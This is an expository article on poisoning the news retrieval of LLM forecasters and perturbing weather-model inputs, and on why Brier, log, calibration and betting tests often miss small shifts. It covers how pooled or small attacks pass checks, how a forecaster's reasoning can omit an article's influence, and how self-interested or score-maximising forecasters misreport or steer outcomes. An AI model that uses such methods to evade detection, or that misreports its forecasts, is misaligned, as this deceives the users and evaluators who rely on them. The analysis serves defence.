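# Adversarial manipulation of AI probability forecasts, and whether scoring rules detect it

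## How AI forecasters work and how their probabilities are scored

An AI forecaster takes a question about the future and returns a probability, or a distribution over a quantity such as rainfall. Most that forecast world events combine a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, with a news search. An outsider who can change what the system reads may therefore be able to change the probability it returns, and the scores used to grade forecasts may or may not reveal the change.

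In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) asked one such system whether Tether, the company behind a widely used dollar-pegged cryptocurrency, would be insolvent in 2025. Using genuine news, the system gave a probability of 0.15. After they added five fabricated articles about reserve shortfalls and regulatory findings to the archive it searched, it gave 0.95. The price on a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay out if the event happens, was 0.09. The question settled as "no".

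This case is extreme, with a shift among the largest in the study and a forecaster that ran on a small open model with 7 billion parameters, but it illustrates the basic quantities. The clean forecast is 0.15 and the attacked forecast is 0.95. The shift, written δ, is the attacked forecast minus the clean forecast, here +0.80.

### From a question to a probability

The forecaster in the Tether case follows a design that Halawi, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). Their system works in six steps.

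1. The language model writes search queries. It also splits the question into sub-questions and writes a query for each, so that a question about an election brings in campaign finances and economic indicators as well as polls.
2. News search services return articles published before the forecast date. This is the retrieval step.
3. A cheaper model looks at the title and first 250 words of each article and rates its relevance to the question. The system drops the low scorers.
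4. The same cheap model summarises the remaining articles, and the 15 most relevant summaries go into the input of the forecasting model.
5. The forecasting model argues for and against the event, weighs the arguments, checks itself for over- and underconfidence, and states a probability. The system repeats this to collect six forecasts, three from a standard model and three from a version trained on forecasts that had beaten the human crowd.
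6. A trimmed mean, which is an average that leaves out the extremes, turns the six into one.

Nothing in step 3 asks whether an article is true. A fabricated report written about exactly the right subject is highly relevant, and in the Tether case all five passed the filter. Step 6 doesn't help much either. Averaging protects against one stray forecast, but here every forecast draws on the same summaries, so a false story that reaches one of them reaches all of them. (Lu and Zhang's version took the median of five forecasts, with the same weakness.)

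Newer systems search more freely. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several agents (copies of a model that can act on their own) each decide what to look up next based on what they have already found. A supervisor agent then identifies where they disagree and runs further searches to settle those points. Language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 0.5, perhaps 0.6 where 0.85 would be right, so a final statistical correction moves the probability further from 0.5. It would do the same to a manipulated forecast of 0.7. On ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, the system's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records.

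Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, cover the whole range, from a single prompt with no search to teams of agents on the open web. They write the task for a yes/no event as

p = P(Z = 1 | I),

where Z is 1 if the event happens and I is the information available when the system makes its forecast. In these terms the attacks that matter here leave the question and the model alone and change I.

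Weather models such as Google DeepMind's FGN (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*) use measurements instead of text. A separate step first merges the measurements into one estimate of the current atmosphere. The model then runs forward from that estimate many times with different random draws. The probability that a storm reaches a city, for example, is the share of simulations in which it does.

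### What the scores measure

All the scores below need settled questions, meaning questions whose outcome is known.

Accuracy is the share of settled questions on which the forecast was on the right side of 0.5. It counts the clean Tether forecast as right and the attacked one as wrong. Its weakness is that it ignores how far a forecast is from 0.5, so it would also count forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 as one right and one wrong.

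The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. For Tether, the score goes from 0.02 to 0.90.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and again lower is better. Some authors leave out the minus sign, which makes higher better. With natural logarithms, Tether's score goes from 0.16 to 3.00. The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. It has no upper limit, and a forecast of exactly 0 for something that then happens gets an infinite score.

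Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If it believes 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while reporting 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.25. Accuracy provides no such incentive, because a forecaster that believes 0.7 expects to be right 70% of the time whether it reports 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99. For this reason, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure for yes/no questions.

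They also warn against comparing Brier scores between question sets. If 5% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who answers 0.05 every time scores 0.0475 with no skill beyond knowing that rate. If half the events happen, a forecaster who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

For forecasts of a quantity, the usual proper score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the Brier score for "will the value be at or below z?" integrated over all z. Alet and colleagues trained FGN to minimise the CRPS.

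Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the events given 70%, about 70% should happen. It is a property of a collection of forecasts, so nobody can say whether the single Tether forecast was calibrated. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts forecasts into bins by their stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

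ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |frequency_b − average forecast_b|.

Discrimination is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains AUROC as a bet about right and wrong answers. For yes/no events, the equivalent bet is that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. AUROC is how often this bet wins, with ties counting half, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average and a perfect score is 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, it would not change if an attacker raised every forecast by the same rule without changing their order.

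One forecaster can be better than another at distinguishing likely outcomes from unlikely ones, yet be worse calibrated. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become Pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the winner. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is better informed but worse calibrated, since one in five of the 10% forecasts came true. The Brier score correctly ranks the second forecaster as better, with a score of 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first (lower is better).

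### Five forecasts under every score

The following forecasts are invented. An attacker has raised two of them, for events C and D, from 0.1 to 0.3.

| Event | Happened? | Clean forecast | Attacked forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | yes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | no | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| D | no | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| E | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With natural logarithms, and five equal bins for the ECE, the scores come out as follows.

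| Measure | Clean | Attacked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | none |
| Brier score | 0.106 | 0.138 | worse |
| Log score | 0.325 | 0.426 | worse |
| ECE | 0.22 | 0.06 | better |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.83 | worse |

Accuracy does not change because no forecast crossed 0.5. The proper scores get worse because C and D did not happen and their forecasts moved away from zero. The ECE improves, even though the attack made the forecasts less informative. Before the attack, B was alone in its bin with a forecast of 0.3 and an observed frequency of 1, a gap of 0.7. After it, three forecasts of 0.3 share the bin and one of the three events happened, so the bin is almost perfectly calibrated.

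Five questions are too few for a reliable ECE, since a single outcome can change it a lot. A more practical problem is that whoever runs a forecaster normally sees only the attacked column. A Brier score of 0.138 looks bad next to 0.106, but without that comparison it could just as well come from a run of hard questions.

### What an attacker may want, and what it can reach

An attacker's most obvious goal is to move the forecast in a chosen direction. Lu and Zhang's attacker tries to raise or lower the probability, ideally past 0.5, but they point out that a shift of 0.2 would already be worth something to a market manipulator. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) considers attackers who invent an extreme event to cause disruption, or hide a real one so that people do not prepare.

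A second possible goal is false confidence. Moving a forecast from 0.7 to 0.95 leaves the answer at "yes" but may persuade someone to stake far more on it. An attacker may instead want to make the forecast too uncertain to act on. Zhang and Stadie (2026) test this in *One Fabrication Is Enough* with two fabricated articles that argue in opposite directions.

Experiments in which an attacker tries to push forecasts in a chosen direction often report the reversal rate, which is the share of forecasts opposing the attacker that moved to the attacker's side. This rate needs a baseline because these systems give somewhat different answers each time they run. When Lu and Zhang ran one forecaster twice with no attack, 12% of its forecasts crossed 0.5 between runs. A reversal rate is evidence that an attack had an effect only if it exceeds this noise floor.

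The attacker with the least access can only publish text. Zhang and Stadie's attacker knows only the question and which way it wants to move the forecast. It cannot see the model, the search queries or the articles they return, and it gets no feedback. It is modest to assume that the attacker can get text into a news archive, because archives take in material from press-release wires and obscure outlets as well as major publishers.

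Altering measurements requires more of an attacker. Imgrund and colleagues consider an attacker who has compromised the data from a weather satellite, perhaps the satellite's own operator. Forecasting centres merge those readings with many others and screen them for errors, so the attacker can make only small changes that pass for ordinary instrument noise. To find small changes that still affect the forecast, the attacker also needs to know the model in detail, including its internal parameters. Such knowledge would be hard to get for a commercial chatbot, but it is realistic for weather forecasting because developers generally publish their leading models in full.

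### Three meanings of "quietly"

People who worry that someone could quietly manipulate a forecaster may have any of three things in mind.

In the first sense, an attack is quiet if the answer stays on the same side of 0.5. Events C and D above are examples. Both 0.1 and 0.3 mean "probably not", so a user who only wants a yes or no gets the same answer from either. But an insurer who set a premium from 0.3 instead of 0.1 would charge three times too much. The Tether attack was not quiet in this sense.

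Quiet can also mean that the average accuracy or score stays the same, even if forecasts on individual questions shift by a large amount. Zhang and Stadie describe how this happens. An attacker who picks directions before the outcome is known will be right about half the time. Forecasts that follow the attacker then improve on some questions and get worse on others, and these changes roughly cancel in the average, even though the forecaster now mostly repeats the attacker's guesses. The changes may not cancel in the same way under a proper score, because it also counts the size of each error.

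The third meaning concerns the written reasoning that comes with a forecast, which may show nothing unusual. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting. They removed genuine articles from its input one at a time and found 460 cases in which the probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning did not change beyond ordinary variation between runs. When they inserted a misleading article instead, the reasoning showed the article's influence much more often. The forecast followed the article without the reasoning mentioning it on only 12 of 489 questions.

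That second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because reasoning that cites a false article warns only readers who already suspect the article. In the Tether case, the reasoning openly cited the fabricated reports as "recent confirmed developments", so it would have looked like a well-sourced forecast to anyone who believed them.

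## What a shifted probability costs under a proper scoring rule

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, any shift away from the true probability makes the expected score worse. But a small shift worsens it so little that it can take thousands of settled questions to distinguish the effect from luck. If the forecaster was already wrong, an attack can improve its score.

The "true probability", p, is how often such an event would happen given the genuine evidence. Nobody can observe p for a single question, but it provides a fixed reference for calculating how much a shift worsens the score on average.

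### Why the honest report scores best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q. Its Brier score will be (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, so the score it expects is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

(Both sides expand to p − 2pq + q².) The first term, p(1 − p), comes from the uncertainty of the event and does not depend on the report. The second, (q − p)², is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. The honest report therefore has a better expected score than any other, which is what "strictly proper" means. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) recounts that Glenn Brier introduced the score in 1950 because he wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

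The same argument works for every proper score. Leonard Savage described the general form in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, gave a rigorous version. It is easiest to state with rewards, where higher is better. Take any convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a function whose graph curves upward like a bowl. Pay the forecaster G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if the event happens and G(q) − qG′(q) if it does not. A forecaster who believes p then expects

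G(q) + (p − q)G′(q).

This is the height, at p, of the straight line that touches the graph of G at q. Such a line never rises above the graph of a convex function, so the most the forecaster can expect is G(p), and it gets that by reporting p. The expected loss from reporting q instead is the gap between graph and line:

d = G(p) − G(q) − (p − q)G′(q).

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. With G(p) = −p(1 − p) it is (q − p)², the Brier penalty. With G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) it is the penalty under the log score,

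p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Savage showed that the Brier penalty is the only symmetric one, apart from rescaling. Under any other proper score, reporting 0.3 when the truth is 0.5 and reporting 0.5 when the truth is 0.3 do not always cost the same.

Elicitation theory, the study of how to get people to reveal what they believe, builds on this result. It deals with whether people report their beliefs honestly. An attacker who plants false news changes the belief itself, and an incentive for honest reporting doesn't correct that. In the Tether case, suppose the system honestly believed 0.95 after reading the fabricated articles. Judged by that belief, reporting 0.95 has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, while reporting the clean forecast of 0.15 has one of 0.6875. Lower scores are better, so the incentive to be honest pushes the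 system towards the manipulated forecast.

Uninformed forecasters can pass many calibration tests, and it is also hard to screen them out with payments. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026), a client offers a self-proclaimed expert a contract that pays according to the report and the outcome. If experts cannot learn anything new after accepting, charlatans will accept any contract that every expert would accept. If experts can gather more evidence at a reasonable cost, the client can design a contract that all of them would accept and that a charlatan would reject under at least some beliefs. AI forecasters also gather evidence, but this result may not apply to them, because the experts in the model know how reliable each piece of evidence is. A forecaster that mistakes a fabricated article for a genuine one lacks that knowledge, and more searching can mislead it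 further.

### The price of a shift

If the clean forecast equals the event's true probability p and the attacked forecast is p + δ, the expected Brier score worsens by δ². A shift of 0.2 worsens it by 0.04, and a shift of 0.05 worsens it by only 0.0025.

Under the log score the price also depends on p. For small shifts, the general formula gives about half the curvature of G times δ². For the log score this comes to

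δ² / (2p(1 − p)).

The denominator shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so the same shift worsens the expected score more there. The table gives exact values for shifts of 0.05.

| True probability | Attacked forecast | Brier cost | Log cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.0025 | 0.0263 |
| 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.0390 |

The move from 0.02 to 0.07 costs five times as much as the move from 0.50 to 0.55. In betting terms this makes sense: odds of 49 to 1 against have become about 13 to 1, while even odds have become only slightly better than even. Playing down a real danger, from 0.07 to 0.02, costs more still. (The approximate formula would put the cost of moving from 0.02 to 0.07 at 0.064. It only works when δ is small compared with both p and 1 − p.)

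### How many questions it takes

These are average costs, and the outcome of any one question moves the score far more. If y is the outcome, the attacked Brier score minus the clean one is

D = (p + δ − y)² − (p − y)² = δ² + 2δ(p − y).

For a shift from 0.50 to 0.55, D is +0.0525 if the event does not happen and −0.0475 if it does. So the attack improves the score on half the questions, and the evaluator has to detect an average D of 0.0025 when the values for individual questions are about twenty times as large, in either direction.

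D has mean δ² and standard deviation 2|δ|√(p(1 − p)). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the mean must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting δ² equal to 2.80 × 2|δ|√(p(1 − p))/√n and solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.85 × 4p(1 − p)/δ².

At p = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, an evaluator needs 3,140 questions to detect the shift reliably. With 500 questions, the evaluator could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.125 or more. These figures assume that the questions are independent. If many concern the same election or war, the evaluator needs more.

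The log score does not make a small shift easier to detect, although it is stricter near 0 and 1. Around a given p, it multiplies the average penalty and the random variation by the same factor, so detecting the shift takes the same number of forecasts, n. This is true of every smooth strictly proper score.

A simpler test measures average bias, the mean of forecast minus outcome, which should be near zero for an unbiased forecaster and near δ if an attacker has moved every forecast by δ. It needs only 7.85 × p(1 − p)/δ² questions, or 785 in the example, a quarter of the number needed to compare Brier scores. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) shows that, of two forecasts, the one on the same side of their midpoint as the true probability has the better expected Brier score. A comparison of Brier scores therefore has to distinguish p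 from p + δ/2, while the bias test has to distinguish p from p + δ, and halving the distance quadruples the number of questions needed.

The bias test detects nothing if the attacker raises half the forecasts and lowers the other half. It also performs poorly if the attacker leaves most forecasts unchanged.

| Test (p = 0.5, δ = 0.05) | All questions attacked | One in ten attacked |
|---|---|---|
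| Brier comparison with clean forecasts | 3,140 | 31,400 |
| Average bias, all shifts in the same direction | 785 | 78,500 |

An evaluator who has clean forecasts for comparison still needs about 3,140 attacked questions, but must now go through ten times as many questions to collect them. The bias test now needs a hundred times as many questions, because the unattacked ones dilute the average shift to 0.005 while each adds as much noise as an attacked one.

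Even 31,400 questions are too few after accounting for the ordinary variation between runs. If two clean runs typically differ by 0.05, the evaluator needs about 345,000 questions.

Anyone who has both the clean and the attacked forecasts can detect a shift by comparing them, without knowing the outcomes. Outcomes are needed only to judge which forecast was better.

### Without clean forecasts

An evaluator who has only the attacked forecasts can look for a rise in the average score, but scores vary a lot between questions. For a well-calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Brier scores average 0.167, with a standard deviation of about 0.20. To detect a rise of 0.0025, the evaluator would need about 49,000 questions, even if they knew the clean average exactly. If they also had clean forecasts for the same questions, about 2,100 would be enough. If the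 attacker alters the forecasts on only one question in ten, an evaluator without clean forecasts would need 4.9 million questions.

A change in the mix of questions could also hide the attack completely. If a forecaster always reports the correct base rate, and that rate rises from 5% to 6%, the Brier score worsens by 0.0089, more than three times the effect of shifting every forecast by 0.05. Meteorologists try to correct for this with skill scores, which measure improvement over a simple reference forecast such as the historical average. But as Gneiting and Raftery point out, skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is.

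Another forecaster who answers the same questions makes a better benchmark, because both face the same outcomes. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, use this idea in a contract that pays each expert the amount by which their Brier score beats their rival's, plus a small bonus. An informed expert can expect to earn at least the bonus. An uninformed expert who assumes the worst case, an informed rival, expects to lose money and declines. The contract works even with a single question, but two uninformed experts who give identical forecasts always collect the bonus. Two AI forecasters that search the same news archive could end up in much the same position, since the same false article may shift both their forecasts.

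### When the forecaster was already wrong

So far the clean forecast has been equal to the true probability. Suppose instead that it is p + b, where b is the forecaster's own bias. The attack changes the expected penalty from b² to (b + δ)², a difference of

δ² + 2bδ.

An attack that shifts the forecast in the same direction as its bias does more harm than δ². Shifting it against the bias improves the score as long as |δ| < 2|b|, and the improvement is largest when δ = −b, because the attack then cancels the bias.

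Manipulation could easily improve a language model's score, because these models' forecasts tend to be too close to 0.5. Suppose the true probability is 0.85 and the clean forecast is 0.60. An attacker who raises the forecast to 0.80 cuts the expected excess Brier penalty from 0.0625 to 0.0025. Raising it to 1 still cuts the penalty to 0.0225, so no upward shift makes this forecast worse under the Brier score. Under the log score, a forecast above about 0.97 does worse than the clean one, and a forecast of 1 has an infinite expected penalty.

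Over many questions, the expected Brier score changes by the average of δ² plus twice the average of bδ, where b is the forecaster's original error and δ is the attacker's shift. If the direction of the shifts is unrelated to the forecaster's errors, the second average is near zero and the attack worsens the score overall. But an attacker who mostly raises the probabilities of outcomes that were already likely will tend to correct an underconfident forecaster. An unchanged or improved Brier score in an experiment is therefore poor evidence that the attack failed.

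### Small penalties and reversed decisions

If the original probability is correct, shifting a forecast from 0.48 to 0.52 raises the expected Brier score by 0.0016, and so does shifting it from 0.10 to 0.14. A city that builds a flood barrier when the forecast probability of a flood is above 0.5 would change its decision only after the first shift.

The cost of the reversal depends on θ, the threshold above which the city builds. Costs can be scaled so that an unnecessary barrier costs θ and an unprotected flood costs 1 − θ. Building is then the better choice exactly when p is above θ, and the expected cost of choosing wrongly is |p − θ|, as *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) notes. For p = 0.48 and θ = 0.5, that is 0.02. If each kind of mistake costs $5 million, one unit on this scale is $10 million, so the city expects to lose $200,000.

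Reversing a decision close to the threshold does little harm if the threshold reflects the real consequences of each choice, because the two choices are then almost equally good. The attacker's gain can be much larger. A shift that raises the expected Brier score by 0.0016 can win a builder a $5 million contract that depends on the forecast passing 0.5.

Mark Schervish showed in 1989 how scores and decisions fit together. Every proper score for yes/no events, under mild conditions, is a weighted sum of the costs to imaginary users with different thresholds. If w(θ) is the weight on threshold θ, a shift from p to q has an expected cost of

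∫ |p − θ| w(θ) dθ, taken over the thresholds between p and q.

Users with thresholds outside that range do not change their decision, so they contribute nothing. Henzi and Ziegel list the weights for the common scores. The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2, and the integral for the shift from 0.48 to 0.52 is again 0.0016. The log score has weight 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which grows without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1. Accuracy puts all its weight on the threshold of 0.5.

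An evaluator who knows roughly which probability thresholds people use to make decisions can give those thresholds more weight. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, do this for thresholds between two limits, a and b. They raise every forecast below a to a, lower every forecast above b to b, and compute the Brier score as usual. They then subtract the score that a perfect forecast would get after the same adjustment, and rescale the result.

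A medical example shows that the choice of score can matter. Doctors often recommend the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer exceeds a threshold, which ranges from 1.66% to 3% across guidelines. One of the four models tested was tuned for decisions around 2%. It had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but the best score when the thresholds were restricted to 1.66–3%.

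The restricted score is proper but not strictly proper, so an attacker can change some forecasts without a penalty. With limits of 0.45 and 0.55, a forecast moved from 0.10 to 0.44 gets the same score. This is fine if every user has a threshold near 0.5, but not for an insurer who sets premiums in proportion to the forecast. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) describes a version that gives some thresholds more weight without ignoring the rest.

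### Betting against the forecaster

Another way to test a forecast is to bet against it. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) treats a stated probability as an offer to trade. A forecaster who says 0.55 offers to buy or sell, for 55 cents, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. A sceptic bets at that price and must declare each bet before the outcome is known. The factor by which they multiply their money measures the evidence against the forecaster.

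*Defensive forecasting* describes this as a game over many questions. The sceptic starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a stake s on each question, never risking more than they have. Each question changes their capital by s(y − q). If the forecasts are right, no strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance that their capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

Suppose an attacker has moved a forecast from a correct 0.50 to 0.55. A sceptic who knows the true probability and bets at the forecast's odds to maximise the long-run growth of their money ends up with 0.50/0.55 = 0.91 times their money if the event happens and 0.50/0.45 = 1.11 times if it does not. The logarithm of this factor is the difference between the attacked and the clean log score. It averages 0.005 per question, so multiplying the money by 20 takes about 600 such questions on average. *Every pooling rule has its world*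 (2026) shows that a perfectly informed bettor's advantage also equals users' extra losses added up across all decision thresholds, using the log score's weights.

The main practical advantage of betting is that the evaluator can stop at any time. People who monitor a live forecaster will check the results repeatedly, and ordinary tests raise too many false alarms if they stop as soon as the results look significant. Henzi and Ziegel simulated an evaluator with 600 questions who also checked the results after 150, 300 and 450. A t-test that should have raised a false alarm at most 5% of the time did so 12% of the time, and in other settings the rate reached 15%. Their betting tests keep to the 5% limit however often the evaluator checks, but they are somewhat less likely to detect a real difference.

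Bettors still need good information. A sceptic who has read the same fabricated articles as the forecaster would consider 0.55 a fair price and would not bet.

### Forecasters with something to gain

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only if the forecaster cares about nothing but its score. A small outside interest is enough to make lying worthwhile, because a small lie barely worsens the expected score. Suppose a forecaster is paid $1,000 minus $1,000 times its Brier score. It believes the probability is 0.48, and its client will act if the forecast reaches 0.50. Reporting 0.50 costs the forecaster 40 cents on average, so it will lie if it stands to gain more than that from the client's action.

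There need not be a minimum payment below which a forecaster reports honestly. Suppose the forecaster is penalized $1,000 times its Brier score, and someone pays it $1 for each percentage point by which it raises its report. Its best response is to add 5 points to whatever it believes. More generally, if the penalty is k times the Brier score and the outside payment is v per unit of probability, the report shifts by v/(2k), so doubling k halves the shift but doesn't eliminate it.

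*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that restore experts' incentive to be truthful when they have an interest in the decision. Competition between forecasters can also create an outside interest. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) includes an example in which a forecaster who wants to be selected gains by misreporting, even though the others report truthfully.

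A shift that someone has paid for and one caused by false news look identical in the scores, but better incentives can prevent only the paid one.

### Forecasts that bring about their own outcome

All the derivations above also assume that the forecast has no effect on the event, an assumption John McCarthy stated in his 1956 paper on scoring rules. This assumption often fails for public forecasts, and an attack may then incur no penalty under any of the scores.

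Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is q, the probability of a run becomes

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-fulfilling, since f(q) = q at each of them. If an attacker moves the forecast from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability of a run also rises from 10% to 90%, so the attacked forecast is correct. The expected Brier score is 0.09 both before and after the attack. The attacker may not have to move the forecast all the way to 0.9. If the newspaper keeps updating its forecast to match how depositors react, any forecast above 0.6 moves towards 0.9 without further interference, and any forecast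 below 0.6 moves towards 0.1.

A forecaster that chose its reports only to get the best expected Brier score would do damage here even without an attacker, because under this formula its best choice is to forecast a run with certainty. The run then happens 94.6% of the time, and the expected score is 0.054, better than that of any of the self-fulfilling forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring report is generally not honest. The error can be sizeable even if the influence is weak. If raising the forecast by 10 points raises the true probability by 2, the best-scoring report can be wrong by up to 10 points.

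A forecast can also score badly because people acted on it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low. The warning was useful but gets a bad score, just as a fabricated warning would.

One suggestion is to make a separate forecast for each possible government response, such as the number of disease cases with social distancing and without it. Each forecast then has a fixed target, provided that it affects the outcome only through the government's response. Ordinary proper scoring rules still do not guarantee honesty, because the forecaster can try to steer the government towards whichever response makes the outcome easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having several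 forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss. An easier outcome then helps all of them equally, so none gains by steering towards it.

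## What calibration tests can miss

A calibration test compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies. It can reveal forecasts that are too high or too low on average, but it misses errors that cancel out among questions with the same forecast. It can also miss an attack on a few questions when they are grouped with many honest forecasts.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose half of the events in a question set have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, and an attacker moves every forecast to 0.75. Overall, 75% of the events happen, so the attacked forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Accuracy stays at 75%, because every forecast was above 0.5 and still is.

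| Long-run measure | Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 | All forecasts at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.1875 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A user who acts whenever the probability is above 0.7 should act on half of these questions. With the attacked forecasts they act on all of them, which is a mistake wherever the true probability is 0.6.

The Brier score gets worse because it measures two things at once. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, sort forecasts into bins by their stated value and write the score as a sum:

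Brier score = calibration score + refinement score.

The calibration score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency in its bin. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within each bin, so it is low if the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Pooling the two kinds of event leaves the calibration score at zero and raises the refinement score from 0.165 to 0.1875. Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone.

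*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) identifies exactly which distortions pass a calibration test. The forecaster in the paper knows the true probabilities but wants to influence a user, who follows the forecasts as long as they pass the test. Over the long run, the forecasts that pass are the mean-preserving contractions of the truthful ones. The forecaster makes such a contraction by pooling questions with different true probabilities and giving every question in a pool the pool's average probability. It may also split questions with the same true probability between several pools.

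The proof assumes that the process behind the events is stationary (its statistical behaviour does not change over time) and ergodic (one long record is representative of it). The forecaster can produce any contraction that uses finitely many forecasts. A version of the condition holds for any process. A forecaster who uses finitely many values is calibrated exactly when, for each value, the average true probability of the questions that receive it approaches that value. If the clean forecasts were correct, an attack therefore passes a calibration test when the shifts average zero among the questions that receive the same forecast. In the example, the shifts are −0.15 and +0.15.

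Jain and Perchet illustrate this with weather that stays the same from day to day 80% of the time. The true probability of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who pools these cases to produce forecasts of 60% and 40% still passes a calibration test, while one who exaggerates the probabilities to 100% and 0% fails. In this example, the pooling would be detectable from accuracy, which drops from 80% to 60%.

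Pooling can involve large errors on individual questions. In another of their examples, a financial platform forecasts whether a market will be in its good state, and the true probability is always 5% or 95%. Vague forecasts keep users on the platform for longer, but the platform also wants a reputation for precision. For some weightings of these two aims, the best strategy that keeps it calibrated is to announce only 15% and 85%. To stay calibrated, it announces 85% on one in nine of the days when the true probability is 5%.

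Calibration does limit what a manipulator can gain. Suppose the user in the first example acts only at 0.8 or above. The manipulator can pool all the 0.9 events with half the 0.6 events, because the pool averages exactly 0.8. The user then acts on 75% of the questions instead of 50%. Adding more 0.6 events would bring the average below 0.8.

The user cannot discover the pooling from the forecasts and outcomes alone. Jain and Perchet prove that if someone always chooses the best action for a calibrated forecast, no other fixed response to the forecasts would have done better in the long run. If the user only sees forecasts of 0.75, acting every time is the best fixed response. To do better, they would need to know which events were the 0.6 ones.

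The attacker's goal therefore affects how well a calibration test works. False confidence is easy to detect: if an attack moves forecasts from a correct 0.7 to 0.95, a test needs about 13 such questions for an 80% chance of detecting it, provided that no unmanipulated forecasts share the bin. Attacks that make forecasts vaguer are harder to detect. If half of the events have a true probability of 0.9 and half 0.1, moving every forecast to 0.5 removes all the information about which events are more likely, but the forecasts remain perfectly calibrated.

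### Passing without any knowledge

Pooling requires a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. An older line of research asks whether a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass.

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra treat forecasting as a game against Nature, an imaginary opponent who picks the outcomes. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can win by working out each forecast in advance, making the event happen if the forecast is below 0.5, and preventing it otherwise. But if the forecaster chooses partly at random, Nature cannot anticipate the exact forecast. Foster and Vohra proved that such a forecaster can guarantee calibration against any sequence of outcomes, using only the record of past forecasts and outcomes.

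Gupta and Ramdas (2022) report in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that randomized methods reduce calibration error to within a small tolerance at a rate proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts. An honest forecaster's chance errors shrink at the same rate, so collecting more data does not distinguish an honest forecaster from one using these methods.

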